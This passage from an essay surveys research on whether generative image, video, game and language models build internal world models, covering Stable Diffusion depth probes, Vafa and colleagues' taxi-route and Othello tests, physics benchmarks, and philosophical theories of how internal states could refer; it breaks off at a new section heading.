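Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for two facts in the image model's activations: which pixels belong to the main foreground object, and how far away each part of the scene is. The training pictures had no depth labels. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and discarded unsuitable ones, such as distorted pictures and flat black-and-white comic art, which left 617. They used two other networks, TRACER and MiDaS, to label the foreground and the relative depth in the finished pictures. They then trained linear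 probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the remaining 371.

As controls, they also tested an untrained copy of the network and the separate network that Stable Diffusion uses to compress and decompress pictures. If a probe on the compression network did just as well, the depth information might already be in the compressed picture.

| Network probed | Denoising step | Foreground overlap (1 is perfect) | Depth error (0 is perfect) |
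|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion's denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained denoiser | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Compression network | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Compression network | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The probe did far better on the trained denoiser than on the untrained one. It could outline the foreground object at the second step, when a person would see little but noise. In one example, a hotel room, it had recovered the layout by step 5, whereas MiDaS failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11. The denoiser therefore seems to determine the general arrangement of a scene before it fills in the details.

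The researchers next edited the activations while keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. They shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the new outline, and then they let the network finish the picture. The median overlap between the new outline and the object in the finished picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the edit. Shifting the depth map in the same way gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02.

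So the network does use these representations, but most of the edits did not test distance directly. They moved an outline or a depth map across the flat picture, and a model could move an object to the left without representing how far away it is. In a smaller experiment that tested distance more directly, the researchers added a second object to the depth map and gradually increased its distance. In their examples, the object appeared farther back in the finished picture, sometimes blurred or smaller. However, they had already shrunk its outline to fit the rules of perspective, so its smaller size is not independent evidence that the network represents distance. They also had to make these edits by hand and did not measure the effect across the whole collection.

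Depth labels are less reliable than labels for an Othello board. A generated picture has no original scene in which to measure distances, and on the projection account many different arrangements fit it. MiDaS outputs one of them, based on what it learned about typical scenes. Agreement between a probe on Stable Diffusion and MiDaS shows that the two networks resolve the ambiguity in a similar way. This is still interesting because people usually resolve it that way too, but it cannot establish that the depth is correct.

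It is also unclear how much the captions contributed. Phrases such as "in front of" describe depth, and captions name the objects that tend to be in the foreground. Captions are probably not essential, since Web-DINO was trained without them and still supports good depth estimates. Repeating the probes and edits on a diffusion model trained without captions would be a more direct test.

### Shadows and straight lines

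If a generator has recovered a scene in detail, its pictures should follow the rules of projection. Parallel edges, such as the top and bottom of a row of windows, should point towards a single vanishing point. In sunlight, the lines from the corners of objects to their shadows should be consistent with a single position of the sun.

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues found that generated pictures differ from photographs in these respects. They used captions of real indoor and outdoor photographs to generate matching pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α. An ordinary classifier given the pixels could identify most of the generated pictures, perhaps from subtle traces of texture or colour, so they focused on pictures that it classified wrongly or with low confidence.

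They then trained three classifiers on geometric information alone. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third an estimate of how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points. On the difficult pictures, their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The score is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen generated picture as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen photograph, so guessing would give 0.5.

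Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the generators could not reliably reproduce the geometry of real pictures. Their examples include clear errors, such as misaligned shadows and edges that miss the vanishing point. But the scores alone don't show how common such errors are. If a generator favoured simpler rooms or more central viewpoints than the photographers did, a classifier could detect this from the lines even if every line was in correct perspective. The researchers used maps of which regions influenced the classifiers to argue that the classifiers were responding to real errors, but these maps are suggestive at best.

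On the projection account, even a picture with bad perspective is a projection of some scene. It could be an accurate view of a building with crooked walls, or of a flat poster. The perspective is bad because no *likely* scene fits the picture, and a good predictor is supposed to learn which scenes are likely.

These errors are compatible with the depth information that Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found. Their best probes read a grid of only 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the finished picture. A network can represent a receding wall at that scale and still draw its edges a few degrees off.

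All four generators in this comparison date from 2023 and learned from captions. The result is therefore little evidence about whether captions help or hinder a model's geometry, and it may not hold for the generators of 2026. Testing whether the errors remain would require running the same three classifiers on pictures from current models.

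## When accurate prediction does not bring a coherent model of the world

A picture whose shadows point to two different suns can look right almost everywhere, because few of its pixels depend on where the sun is. Models of other data can have the same kind of inconsistency and still predict well on average. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

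Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the rules completely if it gives some probability to every legal token and none to any illegal one. The Connect Four program shows that a model can be almost right about the next token but far from right about the hidden state, because two different positions may allow the same moves for the next hundred turns.

### Two routes to one corner

Suppose two drivers in a city with a regular street grid have the same start and destination. One goes a block east and then a block north, and the other goes north first and then east. They arrive at the same corner, so the same onward routes are open to both. A third driver goes two blocks east and one north, and ends up a block east of them. All three can now drive north, but the third driver's street ends after two blocks, while the other drivers' street continues.

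Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two tests. Let q(*s*) be the state a history *s* leads to, in this case the current corner and the destination. Let C(*s*) be the set of continuations the model accepts after *s*, meaning those in which it gives every token a probability above 1%.

- **Compression:** if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then C(s₁) and C(s₂) should be the same.
- **Distinction:** if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then C(s₁) and C(s₂) should differ where the legal continuations differ.

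The distinction test gives two scores. Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. For example, "north, north, north" is legal for the first driver but not for the third, so a model that accepts it for both has lower recall. Precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real.

### Taxi routes and Othello

To apply the tests, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training text contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One set of routes followed the shortest paths, a second followed the shortest paths after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third wandered at random. They trained a transformer on each set without giving it the map.

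By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Their most probable next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection from their activations 91% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model produced the true shortest route for 97% of the start and destination pairs that were not in its training data.

The researchers also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random legal moves. Finally, they forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, and the model continued from there.

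| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Fully legal, no detours | Fully legal, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random taxi routes | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 65% | 27% | 100% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

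When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns, its share of legal routes fell from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random routes still produced legal routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

The probe read the shortest-path model's location correctly 91% of the time, yet that model passed the compression test for only 10% of states. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the model's predictions depend on the route the driver took to a location. The network trained on random Othello games did well on both kinds of test, which strengthens the case that it represents the board.

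In the compression test, a state counts as a failure if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other, so a model with an accurate map and a small error rate could fail often over long routes. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the random-route model scored 100% instead of 50%.

They tested whether the errors were only scattered mistakes of this kind by reconstructing a map from the random-route model's output. Their method used real streets where it could and added a false street only when a generated route required one. The resulting map had streets that left a corner in one direction and arrived from another, and some that would have needed flyovers. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one.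 So the model's errors were not just random mistakes on top of a correct map.

The low scores for shortest routes and championship games should be interpreted more cautiously. Strong Othello players avoid many legal moves, so a good predictor may rightly give some of those moves a probability below 1%. Two game histories that reach the same board can also point to different players, and the predictions should then differ. The detour test avoids these problems because it counts only illegal moves as errors.

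Even so, the collapse in championship Othello is less surprising than it looks. Li and colleagues found that this network's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time. When 10% of moves are detours, the network chooses about 54 of the 60 moves in a full game. If its errors were independent, it would finish only about 6% of games without an illegal move (0.9483⁵⁴), close to the 5% that Vafa and colleagues observed. The detours may have taken the network away from the few familiar games it produces without them.

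### Orbits without gravity

A model can also track a state well enough for its original task but fail to use it for anything else. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force, which also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits had also learned the force that explains them.

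They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of the positions of the planets and the sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on each orbit. The model's predictions for the other points were poor.

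A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model could not have learned the mass from the orbits. But the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The model only had to predict a force that points at the sun and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the model on force strengths from thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was close to Newton's, and three did not include distance at all. A simple method that was given the true masses and positions and copied from the most similar known cases led to the correct law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

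According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which starts from this experiment, the reason for the failure remained unclear. Part of the explanation may be that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces, as Kepler's success shows. A model could fail to derive forces and still recover the hidden state of positions, velocities and masses.

In another of the 2025 experiments, Vafa and colleagues tested the hidden state more directly by training copies of the model on small sets of examples in which the answer was a simple function of that state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones. A model trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the paths, did just as poorly.

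They also applied this method to Othello. They took a network that predicted legal moves and trained it to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board still had exactly the right legal moves. In their words, the network recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves. In a separate test, they trained networks on 100 examples at a time, with an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each board. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves.

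This is compatible with the result from Nanda and colleagues' probe, which read 99.6% of squares correctly, because a network's activations can contain the whole board while the set of legal moves has more influence on what it learns from a few new examples. The researchers' conclusion that such networks don't use the board on new tasks is too strong. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves identified the colour with more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

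### Simulated balls and filmed experiments

Video offers a simpler test of whether a model has learned a physical law. If a ball moves at constant speed, its next position is x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1), so two frames are enough to predict the rest. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models on simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. They gave the models three opening frames and no text.

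For balls rolling at speeds within the training range, the largest model's average speed error was 0.012, barely more than the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the pictures. The error was 0.427 outside the range of speeds or sizes used in training, and increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos did not reliably reduce this error.

A model trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball slow down or speed up until it resembled the training examples. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed the direction of a slow ball moving right. A third, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball or a blue ball into a square in all 1,400 tests.

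Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the nearest training example instead of learning general rules. The training videos didn't strictly rule out what the last model did, because they were consistent with the rule that everything red is round. But they were equally consistent with the simpler rule that things keep their shape.

The models did much better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues made each scene from four of eight object types, such as bars, jars and balls, which allowed 70 combinations. Human viewers judged a model's videos physically implausible for 67% of new combinations when it had trained on 6 combinations, and for 10% when it had trained on 60.

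*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests commercial and research models on real events. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has films of 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives either the last frame or several frames of the first three seconds, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on how closely the generated video matches the real film in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and set the scale so that the second take would score 100.

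The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given one. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can analyse video, had to pick out the generated video from a pair. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of the model Lumiere.

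Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. This doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is not a mistake about physics. One example shows more clearly that a realistic video can break the laws of physics. Shown a burning match being lowered into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 generated a video in which every frame looked realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere and caught light.

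These scores are for models available by January 2025, and later work has also questioned the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 198 test videos and found unclear descriptions for 69 and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. They ran six newer models, including Sora 2, Wan 2.2 and Grok Imagine Video, on both versions. The two rankings agreed only moderately (Kendall's τ of 0.46), with about one pair of models in four changing order. The original scores are therefore an unreliable guide to which model is better at physics.

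Written prompts also make it harder to tell what a model has learned from video. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene or because the prompt says that it falls. Rädsch and colleagues try to prevent this by writing prompts that describe the setup but not the result. Kang and colleagues' models had no prompts, so they are better evidence of what a model learns about motion from video alone.

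### Whether the type of data matters

Language models fail in similar ways. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. The researchers then gave the models two different sets of clues that left the same seating plans possible, and so described the same state, and asked whether a further clue was consistent with each set. GPT-4 passed this compression test for only 21% of states, and the best model passed it for 53%.

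The 2025 study of orbits also included three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of those positions. The models had to predict the force at the others, without being told that the numbers were forces.

Anyone who recognises the inverse-square law can do this with one multiplication and one division. In the published example prompt, one known force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a point where r² is about 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. At the last point r² is about 657, so the force there should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' answers were poor, although their training texts must have stated Newton's law many times. The test was small and dates from mid-2025, so newer models may do better, but it shows that models trained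 on language can have this problem too.

So these failures do not separate language from other data. The variety of the training examples seems to matter more. Models did better when trained on random taxi routes than on shortest routes, on random Othello games than on championship games, and on 60 combinations of objects than on 6. Some of these comparisons also differ in the amount of data. The random-route model, for example, learned from 91 million routes and the shortest-route model from 2.9 million. But quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because a model trained on 31 million routes with traffic, and as large as the random-route model, did no better than the shortest-route model.

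The type of data affects which failures are possible. A ball can move faster than any ball in the training videos, but every Othello move uses one of the same 64 squares. Pictures can also leave out a detail that decides what happens next, which an Othello record never does. Kang and colleagues show a ball approaching a gap of almost exactly its own width, where a difference of one pixel determines whether it passes through.

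### Partial models and interpretation

People also predict well with partial or inconsistent models. Kepler predicted the motion of the planets without a law of gravity, and Kang and colleagues remark that it took scientists centuries to formulate Newton's laws. Somebody may know two routes to a station for years before noticing that both pass the same church. Until then, they think there are two churches, but we would still say that they understand directions to the station. If interpretation required a fully coherent model of the world, we could interpret few people.

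This reply is right about what interpretation requires, but it doesn't show that the taxi models interpret directions. We have other reasons to think the person's two ideas are about one church, since the person has walked past it and would combine the ideas if a friend pointed out the mistake. For the taxi models, the main evidence that the directions stand for places is how the models continue the routes, and the compression test calls that evidence into question.

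If a list of directions stands for a corner in a model, the model should make mostly the same predictions from any two lists that lead there. When its predictions depend heavily on the route, its internal state is at least partly a record of the route, and "the corner" is the researchers' description of that state. This is evidence against the specific claim that the directions stand for the corner in the model. The model may still interpret the directions in some way, since its predictions might be consistent for a smaller area or for the kinds of route it trained on.

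The more a model's streets conflict with one another, the less its predictions support the claim that it has even a mistaken map of Manhattan, because a mistaken map must still represent Manhattan. Passing both tests would not show what a model represents, either. The network trained on random Othello games passes both almost perfectly, but its internal states would match 64 coloured lamps as well as they match the discs.

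## What would make an internal state refer to something

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1981) imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. He denied that the line depicts Churchill. The ant has never encountered Churchill or a picture of him, and it could have left the same line if he had never lived. A passer-by could use the line as a picture of Churchill, but the likeness alone doesn't make it one.

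A network's internal states can resemble something in a more abstract way, by having the same pattern of relations. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, criticising Bertrand Russell's theory of perception, pointed out how little such a match establishes. Suppose a network keeps 64 records, one for each square of an Othello board, and a relation R holds between the records of neighbouring squares. Now take any 64 books and pair each record *a* with a different book, f(*a*). We can define a relation S between books by a simple rule:

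S(f(*a*), f(*b*)) holds exactly when R(*a*, *b*) holds.

Under S, the books have the same structure as the records, even if they are scattered across 64 houses. We could do the same with any other collection with enough members. The books don't need to do anything, unlike the 64 lamps in the earlier example, which needed switches that followed the rules of Othello.

Structure alone doesn't distinguish artificial relations, such as S, from natural ones, such as standing side by side on a shelf. A theory of reference therefore has to add something to structure, such as a requirement that the relation be natural.

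### Connection, function and use

One candidate is a causal connection that carries information, like the one between fire and smoke. Cells in the brain's first visual area have this kind of connection to edges, because some of them usually fire when an edge is in view. The ant's line has no such connection to Churchill. But smoke carries information even on an empty hillside, where it represents nothing to anyone, so many theories also require a system to use the information. Relying on causes also makes error hard to explain. If a cell is about whatever makes it fire, then when a trick of the light makes it fire, we could say that it correctly indicates "an edge or a trick of the light", and it would never be wrong.

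If a state has a function, it can be in error. If evolution preserved these cells because they responded to edges, then their function is to detect edges, and a cell that fires when there is no edge has made an error. Training might give a network's states functions in the same way, if it strengthens them because of the information they carry.

Structure can also contribute if a system uses it, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Each "place cell" in a rat's brain fires mainly at one location, and cells for adjacent locations have strong connections. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses this match between connections and distances to find the shortest path to a goal. Williams takes two conditions from the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea:

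- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must respond to the internal relations. Brain cells may differ slightly in colour, and these differences might match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
- **Success relevance:** the system must do better at its task when the match is closer. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog to catch flies.

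The second condition answers Newman, because the network's match with the scattered books explains nothing that it does well.

### What training rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models have both the connections and the functions needed for reference. The models are connected to things in the world through the people who wrote the training texts. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the term from others.

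Function is harder to establish, because ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, even when the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and engineers train the language model to score well with that network. An answer can now score badly because it is false. If training preserves an internal state because that state helps produce true answers, the state has the function of carrying information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything.

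They also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind. In an experiment they cite, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes and asked it for the codes of other colours. Its answers could be wrong about the colours, although nobody had trained it for this task.

Williams agrees that the training history determines what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. On Williams's account, a model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if it was trained only on prediction, because that is what people still write, but fails if human feedback has trained it to be truthful.

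The example also shows a weakness in the argument from feedback. Raters who hadn't heard the news would keep rewarding "Warsaw", so this training responds directly to what raters believe and only indirectly to facts about Poland. Ordinary text also reflects what its writers believe. Feedback still differs from prediction, because raters try to penalise falsehoods while prediction rewards a model for reproducing the ones in its training text. But the difference is smaller than the contrast between "truth" and "the next token" suggests.

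Other critics think the conditions are too easy to meet. When Coelho Mollo and Millière defended the final, 2026 version of their paper in a blog post, one commenter replied that engineers also select the internal states of a simple controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. A defender could accept that the controller represents temperature. But reference in this sense requires very little, and finding it in a language model would be less remarkable.

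In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how representations connect to things in the world rather than to other representations, but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

### A city, a distance and a disc

The three accounts give different results for different internal states. The table applies them to the states for a city's location in a language model, an object's distance in the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the disc on one square in the Othello-GPT trained on random games.

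| Internal state | Causal connection | Function from training | Use of a structural match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of Warsaw | through the people who wrote about it | more plausible after human feedback | later steps use it, but the match may be with word statistics |
| Distance of an object | to real scenes in training photographs, but not in generated pictures | plausible for distance as it appears | edits change the picture, though few tested distance directly |
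| Disc on d4 | to the program that generated the games | plausible, because the position determines the legal moves | strong evidence from edits |

Williams discusses work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to read the locations of places from the activations of the language models Llama 2 and Pythia. This internal map could have arisen because the model uses its match with the cities' real positions or its match with patterns of word use. Writers often mention neighbouring cities together, so a map of word use would also look roughly like a map of the world.

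Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo the name of a city, then pushed their activations away from those that a probe associated with the city's true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly.

Williams sees two gaps in this evidence. First, the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models were trained only to predict text. Success for such a model should be measured by how well it predicts text, even if it uses real geography to do so. Second, the researchers changed only the match with real geography and didn't test whether a similar change to the match with word statistics would have mattered more. Williams proposes changing each match separately to see which affects performance more. This requires cases where geography and word statistics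 differ, such as "Australia", which probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra".

There is better evidence that models respond to the relations between their internal states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that a model about to answer "Poland" answered "Warsaw" after it added a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector in other prompts could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result supports causal sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether the relation between "Poland" and "Warsaw" in the model corresponds to a political fact or to a pattern in how people write.

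Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images help much with reference. They see no way for CLIP's training on captions to give its internal states functions that involve the world, and they add in the blog post that a model with pixels as input may represent only patterns of pixels.

This argument doesn't settle the case of models that predict pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that a model can acquire the function of tracking an Othello board because doing so helps it predict moves. Tracking distance can also help a model predict pixels, as the road sign example showed. If predicting moves can give a state a function, predicting pixels could too.

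But the internal state may have a slightly different function, because prediction rewards tracking distance as it appears in the picture, which is usually, but not always, the real distance. In a photograph of a theatre stage with hills painted on the backdrop, for example, the canvas is a few metres behind the actors, but the hills look miles away. A model that treats the hills as distant will predict their faint colours and small trees well, so training will do little to correct it.

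A robot's training could correct this mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from combinations of pictures, language, and a robot's body positions and actions. If a robot controlled by such a model tried to drive towards the painted hills, it would hit the canvas. Training that penalised the collision would favour internal states that track how far away the canvas is.

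The edits to Stable Diffusion showed that the network uses its depth information, but they didn't compare measured distance with apparent distance. To apply Williams's test, we could add noise to photographs of scenes with measured distances, including some with painted backdrops. We could then edit the network's depth information to match either the measured or the apparent distances, and compare how well it removes the noise in each case.

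Othello-GPT meets Williams's conditions most clearly. When Li and colleagues edited the model's internal record of the board, its later processing changed in response. The model succeeds when it predicts legal moves, and an incorrect record would lead it to predict illegal ones. What the record matches is less clear, because the randomly generated games had no players or physical discs.

### Light and language

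Image models might seem to have an advantage over language models, because light connects a photograph to its scene whatever the photographer believes. A photograph of one identical twin shows that twin, even if the photographer mistakes her for the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge a possible advantage of this kind, since pictures resemble what they show and so may give a model more direct access than words do to properties such as shape.

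Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives another reason to treat the cases differently. Freeborn holds that understanding requires an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable link to its target and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn separates the question of whether a language model understands language from whether this gives it an understanding of the world. A model trained on photographs doesn't have to learn about the world through language.

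Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that better data would not be enough to make a model's internal states refer to things. In it, millions of people have implants that record everything they see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far more information about the world than a language model. But it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world, without having any of its own, so it would differ from a language model only in degree.

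*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives an argument that favours words. It replaces Putnam's picture of Churchill with a sentence. Some ants leave a track that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

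Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and that sentence was false. He can still refer to Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so that belief can't connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Putnam and Kripke in explaining the connection by the history of the name. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because other speakers can tell them apart.

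If a language model belongs to such a community, its words can refer in the same way, because each word has a history of use. The model doesn't need any experience of the things the words name. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that language models belong to the community. They ask us to imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

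The name "Peano" is already connected to a person through its past use, so a new sentence containing it can refer to him. A generated picture doesn't inherit reference this way, because it doesn't record an actual scene. Language models therefore have an advantage when they generate something new, while photographs give image models better evidence of features such as shape and distance.

The advantage depends on what a speaker must contribute. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that history isn't enough for reference, because Kripke also requires a speaker to intend to use a name as others use it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, but think it could be very simple, since children refer to things without thinking about language communities. They leave open whether language models can have it, since it may require, for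 example, consciousness or goals, and sceptics can argue that language models have neither.

Their argument also concerns the words that a model produces, not the activations inside it. "Warsaw" could refer to Warsaw in a model's answer even if no internal state did, just as it does on a road sign. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes the related criticism that a chain of use may connect "Paris" to Paris but doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee argues that training turns the ways people use and correct words into numerical relations inside the model, and that these relations could support a limited kind of reference derived from human language. This account gives the internal states a role, but Williams's question about word statistics still applies to them.

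No community of speakers produces the moves in synthetic games, but the moves may inherit reference from their notation. Players use "d3" for a particular square, and the programmers who generated the games adopted the same label. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the token could refer to that kind of square, though not to any particular disc.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows that what a word refers to can depend on more than what its speakers believe. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Even before anyone knows any chemistry, "water" refers to different liquids in the two places, although speakers believe the same things about them.

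Similarly, suppose two programmers each generate random Othello games to train a network. One uses letters for columns and numbers for rows, and the other does the reverse. Because a random game is as likely as its reflection, the two could produce identical files and train identical networks. But "d3" would name one square in one notation and a different square in the other. If the notation determines what the tokens refer to, then nothing inside the network does.

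### Which board does Othello-GPT represent?

A program generated the random games without anyone placing a disc on a board. It had to work out which moves were legal, so it presumably kept a record of each position in memory, and that record helped cause the moves. On a purely causal account, the network's internal board might therefore be about numbers in that program's memory. This seems wrong, because we could type in a legal game by hand, without such a program, and judge the network's board by the same rules.

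An abstract board is a better candidate. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe games as having their own "worlds" of pieces, positions and moves. They suggest that learning to predict moves may give a network the function of tracking positions in such a world. This would supply the standard of error that the probes lacked. If someone edited the network's record of d4 to white after Black opened with d3, the record would be wrong, even if no researcher had labelled the square, because it would no longer do what training preserved it to do.

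The 64 coloured lamps are also less of a problem if the board is abstract. People can play Othello with plastic discs, on a screen or with lamps, as long as they follow the rules. The lamps are then another board for the same game, not a competing candidate for what the state refers to. The choice between d3 and c4 disappears too, because the reflected game has exactly the same structure. It arises only when we connect the game to a notation or a physical board.

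This solution has drawbacks. Abstract boards don't cause anything, so the connection has to run through the people who followed the rules or wrote them into a program. It also makes reference much easier to achieve, since a network needs little more than the right structure and a use for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations alone may fix the meaning of logical words such as "and", but they think games are different because pieces and positions lie outside language. For random games, the difference from logical words is small, since a disc that nobody has placed is only a position in a pattern of rules.

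Li and colleagues successfully edited the network's state to represent boards that no legal game can reach, which is evidence against the sceptical view that the state refers to nothing and merely summarises the earlier moves. The edited state matched a possible arrangement of discs, but it couldn't be a summary of any possible game.

The sceptic can reply that the state combines 64 separate summaries, each of which could occur in some game, and this is hard to rule out. A frog's snapping at small black specks may have the function of catching flies, and we can separate the two descriptions by showing the frog a speck that isn't a fly. But in legal Othello games the position always follows from the earlier moves, so nothing in the training data could separate tracking the position from tracking the moves. The two differ only in the edits, where the network's predictions follow the position.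 This makes an abstract board more plausible than no board, but I would not put more weight on the edits than that.

The case that a network represents real boards is stronger for the one trained on championship games, because its training data came from moves that particular people made with particular discs. But the network would form an internal board in the same way if it were given a legal game that nobody has ever played.

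## Representing what is absent, past, possible or unreal

People can discuss a game that nobody has played as easily as one in front of them. In *The Origin of Speech*, the linguist Charles Hockett (1960) listed 13 design features that he thought all human languages share. One is displacement, the ability to talk about things "remote in space or time (or both)" from the conversation. Hockett thought ape calls lack displacement but bee dances have it. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, moving faster the closer the nectar is.

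Hockett's definition covers the past and the distant, but people also talk about what might have happened and about what never could. For predictive models, it helps to separate three cases:

- **Unseen in the present episode.** An opponent's face-down card is part of the situation that is producing the data, and it may affect what comes next. So is a chair behind the camera.
- **At another time or place.** Yesterday's game is over, and today's moves need not depend on it.
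- **Merely possible or unreal.** A move that a player considered and rejected never became part of any game, and a wizard in a novel never lived anywhere.

### Probabilities over a face-down card

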